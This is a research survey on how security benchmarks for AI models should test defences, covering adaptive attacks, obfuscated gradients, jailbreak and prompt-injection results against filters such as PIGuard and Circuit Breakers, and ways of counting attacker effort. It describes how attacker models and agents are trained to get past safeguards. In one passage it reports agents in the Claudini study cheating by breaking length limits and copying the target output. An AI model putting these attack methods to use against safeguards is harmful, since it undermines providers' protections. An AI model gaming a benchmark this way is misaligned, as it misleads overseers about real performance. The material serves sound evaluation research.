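Of the four attacks, a jailbreak passes the access test most easily. The attacker types into the same text box as any other customer, and the text reaches the model without the kind of degradation that a camera or JPEG compression causes in images. The main exception is an attack that needs token sequences typed text can't produce. The benchmark's judge has to assess whether a reply would really help the attacker.

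It is harder to assess whether an attacker could keep trying. Researchers who study jailbreaks report that providers suspend accounts or apply stricter filters after repeated violations, but benchmarks seldom simulate this. Counting flagged queries would help here too. Suppose a provider closes an account after ten flags. An attack that needs 25 attempts per request, 20 of which are flagged, uses up two accounts per request. If another attack needs 60 attempts but only five are flagged, it uses up half an account. The second attack is cheaper if an account costs more than about 23 times as much as an attempt.

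An attacker can avoid the provider's checks during preparation by developing the prompt on an open model. Debenedetti and colleagues note that image attacks prepared on another model trigger no flags on the target during preparation but succeed less often.

### What real attackers have been seen to do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) make the best-known case for more realistic testing in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none caused by adversarial examples. They then looked at a security company's phishing detector, which gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The pages in a small sample of the rest used tricks that have been known for decades.

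They also studied a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A benchmark that counts queries would rank the winners' method as requiring less effort, although it may have taken them much longer.

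Real systems also have more parts than the models in most papers. Facebook's spam filter has several layers, and the early ones are meant to block bulk attacks, including those that rely on many queries. The filter also takes time to reach a verdict, so an attacker gets slow feedback. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, observe that researchers often study models in isolation, while companies use them inside larger systems.

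Adding components to a system can also create weaknesses. Evtimov and colleagues found that many flaws in the systems they examined came from the code that combined the outputs of several models. Their attacks rarely worked on the first try, even though they knew every component, so they suggest that a system stop responding after several bad inputs.

This evidence doesn't prove that attackers never use gradients, and Apruzzese and colleagues said in a 2023 talk on the paper that they couldn't yet prove it. Their phishing sample included only pages the detector was unsure about, so it would have missed any page that fooled the detector completely. Victims may also fail to notice or report an attack. The evidence does show that simple methods are common and still work, so a benchmark that leaves them out can miss the most likely attacks.

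### Realistic attackers or the worst case?

Gilmer and colleagues want researchers to base the rules of their tests on real attackers. They looked for a convincing example of a product that someone would want to attack and where the change had to be invisible, but didn't find one. Yet more than fifty papers on defences had assumed small changes to a given picture. Some attackers aren't limited to small changes. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture heavily because viewers don't mind. A spammer can write a message from scratch, and a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show it anything.

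They also tested the strongest defence at the time for pictures of handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its limit on pixel changes. When they let the attacker change the background freely while leaving the digit readable, the defence's accuracy dropped to zero. Drawing a line across the picture at random required no knowledge of the model and found an error after a median of six queries.

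The argument for worst-case testing starts from Kerckhoffs's principle, which is to assume that attackers know how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues add that a model that withstands a white-box attacker will also withstand one who knows less, but the reverse isn't true. Attackers improve, and models leak or are published, so a test based on today's attackers may soon be out of date.

Attackers may not need gradients to do similar damage. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used gradients to attack a detector in commercial use. In response to the objection that criminals don't use gradients, it suggests that they could try random changes and keep the best. That is plausible, but the paper assumes it without testing it. The stickers that fooled a real car are stronger evidence, because the researchers prepared them on public models without access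 to the car's own model.

Gilmer and colleagues argue that a defence which causes more errors on ordinary inputs should be presumed to make a system less secure, since an attacker can submit inputs until the system gets one wrong. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of both the Gilmer and Carlini papers, added a separate view to the Gilmer paper. He thinks that it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeat and transfer to other models, and that testers should estimate how often attackers will appear. In one comparison, a defence that lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs was worth using only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from attackers.

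Researchers still disagree about the value of defences that stop only poorly informed attackers. Carlini and colleagues consider such protection a bare minimum that doesn't show whether a model will withstand later attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues think it has value because most real attackers are poorly informed. A company choosing a spam filter for this year could reasonably rely on that argument, but a researcher couldn't use it to support a claim that a model is robust.

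Much of the rest of the dispute comes from failing to separate what the attacker knows from what the attacker may change. The digit defence withstood white-box attackers who had to keep their changes small, then failed against people who knew nothing about it but could draw a line. Robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to attackers who know less only when both obey the same limits on changes. It therefore seems best for a security benchmark to assume that the attacker knows a great deal, and to allow the changes a real attacker could make.

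The kinds of evidence support different claims:

| Evidence | If an attack works | If no attack works |
|---|---|---|
| White-box search within a fixed limit | The model has errors that a search can find, though an outsider may be unable to exploit them | Attackers who know less will probably fail too, if they keep to the same limit |
| Deployable attacks on the complete system | The stated attacker could do this to the version tested | These methods fail for now, but a new method or a new version could change that |
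| Records of real attacks | Attackers already use this method | Very little, because victims may not notice or report attacks |

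## How can a benchmark include adaptive attacks?

An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence under test. The case for such attacks starts from Kerckhoffs's principle, an assumption dating from 1883 that attackers know how the defence works. A defender may still keep some things secret, as a cryptographer keeps a key, but Carlini and colleagues require that the secret be easy to replace if it leaks and that attackers be unable to work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions, but a fixed list of numbers added to every output fails the second, because an attacker who knows what the output should have been can subtract it to recover the list.

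An attack that ignores the defence is a weak test because its inventors tuned it on earlier defences. If it fails, the new defence may have corrected the model's errors or only disrupted the attack's search for them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, compare a final adaptive attack to a final evaluation on unseen test data. The attack has to come after the last change to the defence, and any later change requires a new attack.

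### Defences that hide gradients

Athalye and colleagues examined nine image defences presented as robust to white-box attackers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on hidden (or "obfuscated") gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, and their robustness claims held up.

Hiding a model's gradients makes its errors harder to find but doesn't remove them. Rounding, randomness and long calculations before each label are the usual causes of hidden gradients, and RobustBench excludes classifiers with these features.

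Thermometer encoding, for example, rounds each brightness value down and writes it as a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Raising it to 0.69 changes nothing, because the value is still between 0.6 and 0.7, but raising it to 0.71 turns the seventh digit into a one. The encoding is constant between these jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can still use the jumps, but the gradient doesn't show where they are.

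The defence's inventors tested it with an attack they had built for such encodings, which left an accuracy of 50% on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031, or about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues ran each picture through the real encoding but calculated the gradient as if the digits rose gradually. Accuracy fell to zero. (The testers who corrected MeanSparse's score on RobustBench used a similar replacement.)

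The inventors had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack. The new attack cut this to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training without the encoding. Their own paper contained a warning sign, because images prepared on a different model had reduced accuracy to 67%, even though that attack used less information than the white-box attack.

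Another of the nine defences randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its inventors dismissed an attack on a larger set of random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random resizings and paddings, which reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

Researchers responded by attacking their own defences. Almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then chose 13 recent defences and got past all of them with well-known techniques. Most of these defences had already been tested with adaptive attacks.

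A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Some papers also used a loss that didn't track the attack's success, so even a perfect search would have failed. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. Often only one or two parts of a complicated defence mattered, so the attack could target those. No single strategy worked on all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

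Adversarial training is still the main defense that has held up against adaptive attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes it as robust in practice but hard to scale to large models, ineffective against kinds of change it wasn't trained on, and harmful to accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### Signs that an attack has failed

A tester who gets a good score needs to know whether the defence is strong or the attack is broken. Carlini and colleagues list results that any working attack on an image classifier should produce:

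| Expected result | Likely problem otherwise |
|---|---|
| Many small steps work better than one large step | The longer attack has got stuck |
| A looser perturbation limit raises the success rate, and no limit at all gives 100% | The attack is faulty, since without a limit it could swap in a different picture |
| White-box attacks beat black-box and transfer attacks, picture by picture | The defence hides gradients |
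| Random changes find no errors that the gradient attack missed | The gradient attack overlooks easy errors |
| Doubling the number of steps makes no difference | The attack stopped too early |
| The attack works when the tester switches off the defence or fixes its random choices | Something other than the defence is blocking the attack |
| A newly invented attack breaks a model known to be weak | The new attack may not work on anything |

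Most of these checks take little compute. For the random search, Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images. A benchmark can also run some of the checks automatically, as AutoAttack does when it compares its black-box attack with its gradient attacks.

Passing the checks doesn't prove that an attack is good. Carlini and colleagues call their list neither necessary nor sufficient, and warn that following it without thinking will probably do harm. They expect some useless defences to pass every check, and some of the strongest defences known in 2019 did not pass them all.

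Several checks also make sense for language models, though removing the perturbation limit does not. A tester can give the attack more attempts, switch off the defence or try the attack on a weak model.

### Twelve defences for language models

By 2025, many of these lessons had been lost. Nasr and colleagues found that papers on language-model defences mostly reused static attack sets or ran a generic attack unchanged, which they considered worse than the practice in image research ten years earlier. They attacked 12 defences, choosing for each the method that seemed most likely to work. Their attacks came from four families, all of which repeatedly propose an input, score it, keep the best attempts and adjust:

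- **Gradient search** uses white-box access to choose tokens. Nasr and colleagues used it on only one defence because they consider it unreliable for text.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacker model by rewarding it for success. Each test case got 32 sessions of five attempts.
- **Evolutionary search** has a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts.
- **Human red-teaming** means people trying to break the system by hand. More than 500 took part in an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

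The table shows the results of the automated attacks.

| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks untrusted text, or repeats the user's request | Search | Over 95% each |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | Reinforcement learning; gradients | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
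| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters inputs with a separate model | Search | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters inputs with a separate model | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret test task | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
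| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | Search | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's own paper reported 2%. So for these two defences, as for Spotlighting, static and adaptive tests lead to opposite conclusions.

Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that the attacker knows the defence, and the MELON result measures how much that knowledge helped one attack. MELON runs the agent a second time, with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent still takes the same actions, the instructions for them must have come from the outside text. The search got past this defence 76% of the time without a description of it. With a description, the search soon found text that had different effects in the two runs, and the success rate rose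 to 95%.

The human participants collectively beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting alone. The automated search beat 69% of the subset of challenges that both attempted. The search therefore missed weaknesses that people could find, although the comparison is uneven because hundreds of people competing for money had many more chances to find a good idea than a single search method.

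Nasr and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the defences. They kept each original paper's test where they could, so the tasks, models and attacks differ. PIGuard's 71% may reflect a harder task or a less suitable attack. In the tests of filters, the search also had access to the filter's confidence score, which an outsider normally wouldn't. The results show that an informed attacker with plenty of computing power can beat each defence, but not how much computing power is needed. Whether a benchmark should limit that computing power is a separate dispute.

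### Experts and repeatability

This method would be hard to turn into a benchmark. Someone has to study each defence, choose an attack and adjust it, so a defence's score depends partly on who did the work and how hard they tried. A benchmark needs other testers to be able to repeat its results. The available remedies differ in who fits the attack to the defence:

| Remedy | Who adapts the attack | What others can repeat |
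|---|---|---|
| Open call | Outside researchers | The submitted attack |
| Human competition | Recruited participants | The stored inputs |
| Attacker that adjusts from feedback | A program, using the target's responses | The whole procedure |
| AI agent that writes attacks | The agent, using code and test results | The finished attack, and roughly the process behind it |

RobustBench uses an open call when it ranks models by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. Open calls suit surprising attacks because the organisers don't have to anticipate them. But they depend on someone making the effort, and attacking another team's defence can be slow. Carlini and colleagues mention that rebuilding the defences for the ICLR study took five times as long as testing their security. They want defenders to publish the trained model and a one-line command for running it, so that others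 can skip the rebuilding.

In 2019, about ten papers proposed new defences for every one that re-examined existing defences. A defence may keep a good score in an open call only because nobody has attacked it. The leaderboard could reduce this problem by showing how many serious attacks each defence has withstood.

Competitions ensure that people try to attack the models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts at prompt injection against 13 leading models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, and every model failed at least once. The share of successful attempts ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

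These percentages depend on the participants as well as the models. Beginners lower the success rate, and so do experts who try many wild ideas before finding one that works. Even when the rate is only 0.5%, a persistent attacker can still succeed. If each attempt independently had that chance of working, 200 attempts would produce at least one success about 63% of the time.

A fair contest would also make all the models available for the same period. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports on a contest in which the organisers added OpenAI's o3 model late, and warns that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it. Participants had presumably become more skilled by then.

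Stored attacks also cannot replace the participants. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen, but none worked on any closed model. The team plans to hold new competitions every quarter, which keeps the attacks current but makes it harder to compare results from different rounds.

### Attackers that adjust from feedback

Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, want a standard jailbreak attack that could do for language models what AutoAttack did for image classifiers. They judge attacks by six desiderata:

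- **Efficiency:** the total cost is low, including any training and the scoring of replies.
- **Access:** the attack needs only black-box access.
- **Transferability:** it also works on models and requests that it wasn't prepared on.
- **Harmfulness:** it obtains seriously harmful replies, and more computation makes it better.
- **Applicability:** it takes little manual work to set up and few queries that might alert the defender.
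- **Adaptability:** it adjusts to the defence.

For the last of these, they distinguish "adaptive" from "adapting" attacks. A person designs an adaptive attack for a particular defence. An adapting attack changes itself in response to the target, without being told which defence is in place. They settle for adapting attacks because tailoring attacks by hand takes too much work to do at scale. They criticise the attacks of Nasr and colleagues for needing manual changes, closed software and a huge amount of computation.

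Their own attack, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), trains a language model to write jailbreaks. The attacker model writes prompts, the target replies, and a judge scores how harmful each reply is. Training then makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like the high-scoring ones, and the cycle repeats. Since the attack uses only the final replies, it can treat a model and its filters as a single unit.

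The researchers trained IHO on 60 requests from JailbreakBench and also tested it on the other 40. Each attack could draw 512 replies per request, and a request counted as broken if any reply scored above 0.8 out of 1. The table compares IHO with the best of seven other attacks on each target.

| Target | Best other attack, 60 training requests | IHO, 60 training requests | Best other attack, 40 new requests | IHO, 40 new requests |
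|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 92% | 87% | 88% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) with a filter | 38% | 55% | 55% | 65% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 73% | 73% | 72% | 80% |
| Llama 3 with Circuit Breakers | 32% | 62% | 25% | 72% |
| Llama 3 with Circuit Breakers and a filter | 13% | 35% | 20% | 57% |

IHO has little or no lead on undefended models but a large lead on most of the defended models. For the 40 new requests, the 512 replies don't include the replies used to train the attacker on the other 60 requests, so a full comparison of effort would have to count both.

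These results are still not the worst case. Nasr and colleagues reached 100% against Circuit Breakers, compared with 62% and 72% here. Their study used different requests and a different judge, so the gap doesn't measure the value of tailoring. Still, it would be a mistake to treat the requests that IHO failed on as safe.

The researchers also attacked GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model behind an undisclosed filter, with 128 attempts per request. IHO succeeded on 85% of requests when trained on GLM and 92.5% when trained on Qwen, while two other attacks reached 22.5% and 27.5%. Because the version trained on Qwen did best, the result shows that IHO transfers well, but not that it learned to get round GLM's filter. Transfer was less successful when the training model was much weaker or much stronger than the target.

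IHO also learns whatever the judge rewards, even when the judge is wrong. The researchers had one person check a sample of the replies, then corrected the success rates for false alarms. The rates fell, especially against Circuit Breakers, but IHO stayed ahead.

For prompt injection, *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds an adaptive attacker to AgentDojo and a related benchmark, AgentDyn. The attacker is a language model with a budget of six rounds. It receives the success rates of earlier injections, guesses what kind of defence is active and writes a new injection. It has no access to the user's exact request, so each injection has to work across several requests that lead the agent to the same text.

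The filter PIGuard blocked every static attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of AutoDojo's attacks got through. Nasr and colleagues reached 71% against the same filter with a different agent, a longer search and access to the filter's confidence score. AutoDojo's six rounds were enough to show that PIGuard is vulnerable, but probably too few to measure how vulnerable it is.

AutoDojo did worse than the static attack against some weak defences because its final injection must differ from all the ones it started with. A benchmark that uses AutoDojo should therefore also include the static attacks, and count a case as broken if either kind succeeds.

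AutoDojo also shows that the choice of user tasks affects the result. PIGuard let through 17.3% of attacks when the user spelled out the whole task, but 54.2% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. In the second case, an injection can pass as ordinary content. The defences Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, which restrict the agent's actions, let through at most 11% of attacks for every type of task.

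The low figures for those three could mean that the defences are strong or that the attacker is weak, and tests of current models are ambiguous in the same way. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and three other hardened models strongly resisted every automated jailbreak it tried that doesn't train an attacker model. *AgentDyn* (2026) found that its hand-designed attacks raised the success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 only from 0.9% to 3.0%, and concluded that attacks were lagging behind defences. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* also calls research on automated prompt injection underdeveloped. Since competitors broke all 13 models in the 2026 contest, a low score from an automated attacker is poor evidence that a model is safe.

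Defenders may also leave out a packaged attacker's results when it fails. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, reports that AutoDojo did little better than the original attacks on an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and so omits it from the main adaptive tests. The paper explains the omission, but a benchmark shouldn't let the defender decide whether to report the result. It should require both that result and a run on the undefended agent, which would help to show whether the attack failed because of the defence or because it was weak.

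### AI agents that write attacks

An AI agent could in principle do what the experts did, by reading a defence's code, finding the weak part and writing an attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability on 51 image defences from real research code and 24 from a teaching course, rewritten to be easy to analyse. The agent gets the code and 1,000 images, and must return the images altered within the usual limits. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half its original level.

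The best agent on the teaching versions broke 18 of 24, or 75%. The best on the real code broke 11 of 51, or 21%. Carlini, Rando and colleagues divided the work into steps, which shows where the second agent got stuck:

| Step | Real defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Get the defended model running in a usable form | 31 |
| Obtain gradients through it | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
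| Make a many-step attack work | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures came at the first step, most often because the defence altered its input images in complicated ways that the agent couldn't convert into a usable form. Another nine came at the second step, almost always because part of the defence had no direct gradient. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow. When a defence hid its gradients and the many-step attack failed, the agent never found the right fix, which is the part of the job where the attack most needs to be adapted.

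These results are from early 2025. Agents have become much better at programming since then, so current ones would probably score much higher. The design is still useful because the attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence and a program can verify success. Some of the defences already have published attacks that an agent might have memorised. Giving the agent the relevant attack paper didn't help much in 2025, but a stronger agent might make better use of it.

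In *Claudini* (2026), agents instead write general search algorithms, which then produce the attack text. An agent starts with a library of more than 30 published attacks and their results. It then repeatedly writes a new variant and tests it with a fixed amount of computation, with little or no human help.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. Two separate runs of Claude Opus 4.6 produced algorithms that got 75% and 80% of 40 new dangerous requests past it, compared with 47.5% for the best existing attack. In another experiment, agents developed algorithms on three unrelated models, using random text as the goal. The best one succeeded every time in a simple prompt-injection test against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, while the best existing attack succeeded 82% of the time after automatic tuning.

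The agents also cheated. After running out of real improvements, Claude made the attack text longer than the rules allowed and searched for lucky random seeds. This improved the score it could see but didn't help on new targets. GPT-5.5 found that it could copy the desired output into the starting text. A benchmark that uses such agents therefore has to enforce the limits itself and score the finished attack on targets the agent hasn't seen.

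*Claudini* proposes this kind of automated research as the minimum test for any new defence. That is reasonable for open models, but the method needs gradients, so it can't be used directly on a closed product. It also depends on earlier human work, since the agents mostly combined and tuned known methods and did much worse without the library.

*Claudini* is evidence against the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated, but only for one part of the work, the search for an input that produces a chosen output. In the safeguard experiment, people still chose that output, which made the filter skip its reasoning and approve the message. Tramèr and colleagues found that defences often broke because the attacker picked the right objective, and no agent has yet been shown to pick objectives reliably for unfamiliar defences.

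For now, a benchmark needs two results for each defence. One should come from an adaptive attack that the organisers run unchanged on every entry, so that scores are comparable. The other should be the strongest result from any attack tailored to that defence, reported with its date and what the attacker knew.

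## In what unit should attacker effort be counted?

An attack success rate (ASR) doesn't show how much effort the attacker needed. Ehghaghi and colleagues give the example of two models asked to write a defamatory article. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. If the rules allow ten attempts, both models have an ASR of 100%.

Cryptographers avoid this problem by quoting a system's work factor, the amount of computation an attacker would need to break it. Researchers who attack machine-learning models have no agreed unit. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, list uneven computing budgets among three recurring flaws in robustness tests. The main candidates for a unit measure quite different things:

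| Unit | What it captures | What it hides | What a tester can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target calls | Exposure to rate limits and account bans | Length of the messages, and any work done before sending them | An exact count, even for a closed model |
| Attacker calls (responses from a model that writes the attacks) | How much the attack relies on automatic rewriting | The size and skill of the attacker model | An exact count, if the tester runs the attack |
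| Gradient steps | Length of a white-box search | The amount of work in each step | An exact count, but only with access to the weights |
| Floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications a computer performs | Total computation by all the models | Bans, prices and human work | An estimate from model size and text length, which needs the size of the target |
| Money | Different resources on one scale | Which resource the attacker would run out of first | The tester's own bills, at current prices |
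| Human hours | Work on templates and on adapting an attack | Differences in skill, and earlier work by other people | Only what people write down |

Some researchers count tokens as well as calls. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran each jailbreak with the settings from its original paper, then plotted its ASR against the mean number of tokens per query. PAIR, a rewriting attack, had a high ASR but used far more tokens than several other attacks with competitive results.

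### Passes through an image classifier

Effort is easiest to count for white-box attacks on image classifiers, since these usually involve only one model. The number of rounds is still a poor unit, because one attack may compute a single gradient per round while another restarts its search or tunes its own settings as it runs.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that ranks attacks instead of defences, counts attacker effort in passes through the model. A forward pass computes the model's output for a picture, and a backward pass computes the gradient. A program wrapped around the classifier counts both kinds and allows each attack 2,000 passes per picture, enough for 1,000 rounds of an attack that makes one of each per round. When an attack reaches the limit, the program keeps the best altered picture found so far.

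They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and gave each an optimality score. They took the smallest successful change any attack found for each picture and used these changes to draw a combined curve of accuracy against the perturbation limit. An attack scores 100% if its own curve matches the combined one.

In one test on CIFAR-10, the original version of Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, but a popular software library's version scored only about 26%. The library's version started from five random points instead of one, so it ran out of passes before it could try smaller changes. A researcher comparing a new attack with that version would have found Auto-PGD very easy to beat.

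Attacks that make the same number of passes can still do different amounts of work. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so an attack that splits 2,000 passes evenly between the two does about 1.5 times as much arithmetic as one that makes 2,000 forward passes. Running times can differ even more. On CIFAR-10, two similar iterative attacks, PGD and BIM, made 1,990 and 1,988 passes but took 282 and 692 seconds. They came from different software libraries, so the gap may be due more to the programming than to the attacks.

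### Arithmetic across several models

A jailbreak can involve a target, an attacker model and a judge, all of different sizes, which makes their passes hard to compare. Ehghaghi and colleagues convert everything to FLOPs. To process one token, a language model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so

operations ≈ 2 × N × L

where N is the number of parameters and L is the number of tokens. They use this rule to price one step of three attacks:

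- **Templates:** the target writes a reply and the judge reads it.
- **Rewriting (PAIR):** the same, plus a response from an attacker model with seven billion parameters.
- **Gradient search (GCG):** the target processes 128 candidate texts and computes a gradient, which counts as three more forward passes. It then writes a reply for the judge to read.

Suppose the target and the judge each have eight billion parameters. The reply is 250 tokens long, the judge processes 2,000 tokens, and the text that the gradient search works on has 100 tokens. In trillions of operations (TFLOPs), the parts cost:

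| Part of a step | Calculation | TFLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Target writes a reply | 2 × 8 billion × 250 | 4 |
| Judge reads the reply | 2 × 8 billion × 2,000 | 32 |
| Gradient search | 131 × 2 × 8 billion × 100 | 210 |

A template step therefore takes about 36 TFLOPs and a gradient step about 246. The judge accounts for 89% of the compute in a template step but only 13% in a gradient step.

Ehghaghi and colleagues then draw a risk-compute curve, which plots the share of requests that have succeeded against the average computation per request. Each point on the curve corresponds to a limit on the number of attempts, up to ten. Suppose templates succeed on 30% of requests at the first attempt and on another 20% at the second. Every request gets a first attempt, and the 70% that fail get a second. At 36 TFLOPs per attempt, the average is 36 + 0.7 × 36, or about 61 TFLOPs per request. The curve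 therefore reaches 50% at 61 TFLOPs, which is the "compute to 50% risk". This figure is an average over all requests, including the failures. The computation per success is twice as high, about 122 TFLOPs.

In the Qwen2.5 family, gradient search needed about 20 times as much computation to reach 50% on the 7-billion-parameter model as on the 0.5-billion-parameter model (399.7 TFLOPs versus 20.0). Templates needed only 2.8 times as much (22.8 TFLOPs versus 8.2). Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that a larger model is much better protected against attacks that require a lot of computation but nearly as vulnerable to those that require little.

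They also compared a four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, with a version that had extra safety training. Gradient search succeeded on 36% of requests against the original within ten steps, so it never reached 50%. Against the safety-trained version it succeeded on 67% and reached 50% at 189 TFLOPs. The extra training probably didn't help because it used prompts in natural language, whereas gradient search finds odd token sequences. It did help against rewriting, whose success rate fell from 98% to 75%.

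The ASRs alone would have shown the problem with gradient search. The curve adds more for rewriting, where the two models' lines cross. The original model was harder to jailbreak with little computation, and the safety-trained model was harder with more. A benchmark with a single budget would not have shown this. The average also hides differences between topics. Reaching 50% with templates on the safety-trained model took about five times as much computation for harassment as for cybercrime.

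If an attack never reaches a 50% attack success rate (ASR), its computation counts as infinite, so quite different attacks can get the same score. On one version of the Tulu 3 model, rewriting had an ASR of 42% and gradient search 31%, so both were scored as infinite even though rewriting used much less computation. Readers need the whole curve in such cases.

Other work supports the general approach. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe et al.) found that attack success rises smoothly with the attacker's computation, even against adversarially trained models. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) compared four types of attack by FLOPs and fitted curves in which success rises quickly and then levels off. Attacks that rewrite prompts tended to need less computation than attacks that optimise them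 mathematically.

### Should the attacker pay for the judge?

Some of the totals from Ehghaghi and colleagues are lower than their own formula allows. They report 9.2 TFLOPs for templates and 59.3 for gradient search against the eight-billion-parameter base version of Tulu 3. By their formula, a single step takes about 36 TFLOPs for templates and 246 for gradient search, and an average over whole steps can't be lower than that. The 26 TFLOPs they report for templates against the final version of the model is also too low.

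The length of the judge's input is probably part of the reason. The paper gives an average of 1,800 to 2,200 tokens, but according to its appendix, the judge sees at most 1,000 characters of the request and 1,500 of the reply. That would be around 600 tokens of English, plus a few hundred for the instructions. The template result for the smallest Qwen model, 8.2 TFLOPs, fits a judge input of about 500 tokens, which would use 8 TFLOPs and leave about 0.25 for the target.

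Even with a shorter judge input, a full step would take about 222 TFLOPs, so input length doesn't explain the gradient figure for the base model. The procedure stops as soon as a reply succeeds, so some requests may have succeeded before any optimisation. But the published formula includes all the compute for every step, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The judge uses the same amount of compute whatever the target, so counting it can hide most of the increase with model size when the attack itself uses little compute. Assuming a judge input of 500 tokens, a template attempt without the judge takes about 0.25 TFLOPs on the smallest Qwen model and 3.5 on the largest, or 14 times as much. The largest also needed about twice as many attempts, so the attacker's compute would rise roughly 28 times without the judge, compared with 2.8 times with it.

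The same assumptions give a rise of about 30 times for gradient search, so most of the contrast between the two attacks disappears. These are rough estimates, because Ehghaghi and colleagues don't publish the judge's share of each total. The attacks still differ in ASR after ten steps, which doesn't depend on this accounting. From the smallest model to the largest, ASR fell from 99% to 73% for gradient search and from 99% to 94% for templates.

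Most of the 28-fold rise comes from the compute needed to run a larger model, and only a factor of two comes from extra attempts. Someone who attacks a company's chatbot doesn't run the model and pays whatever the company charges. Counting effort in FLOPs can therefore make a large model look robust just because it takes more compute to run.

The judge's compute should count toward the attacker's effort only if the judge is part of the attack. Boreiko and colleagues, who also count FLOPs, follow this rule. It includes the judge in the rewriting attack, where the attacker model uses each verdict to improve the next prompt, but not in the template attack, where the judge only scores the results for the tester.

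That rule seems right, but an attacker also has to recognise a successful reply, which is easy with ten replies but a lot of work with 10,000. A benchmark should therefore report the judge's compute separately and state what the judge was used for. In the worked example, a gradient step takes about 7 times as much compute as a template step with the judge included, and about 53 times as much without it.

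### Calls to the target

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, argue that FLOPs are the wrong main unit for black-box jailbreaks and that testers should count target calls. They give three reasons:

- Every black-box attack has to call the target, but not every attack uses gradients, an attacker model or a judge of its own.
- Access to the target is scarce in practice because providers limit usage and may suspend accounts.
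- A tester can count calls exactly, whereas outsiders usually can't work out the FLOPs of a closed model.

They add that two attacks can use the same number of FLOPs but differ greatly in how much they expose the attacker. One might send the target a hundred messages, while the other runs a long private search and then sends a single message.

To close some loopholes, the benchmark counts every separate response as a call, even if several arrive in one batch. It also counts refusals, blocked replies and any responses the attack uses to warm up. Testing stops at the first success, and the benchmark reports the attack success rate at every budget from 1 to 100 calls.

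He and colleagues tested 11 attacks this way: three collections of handwritten templates, seven attacks that use an attacker model, and Best-of-N, which keeps making random changes to the prompt. On Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% at 5 calls. TAP's early attempts are better because it uses an attacker model to build and prune a tree of prompts. Best-of-N gained more from further calls, and at 100 calls it led by 96.0% to 91.5%.

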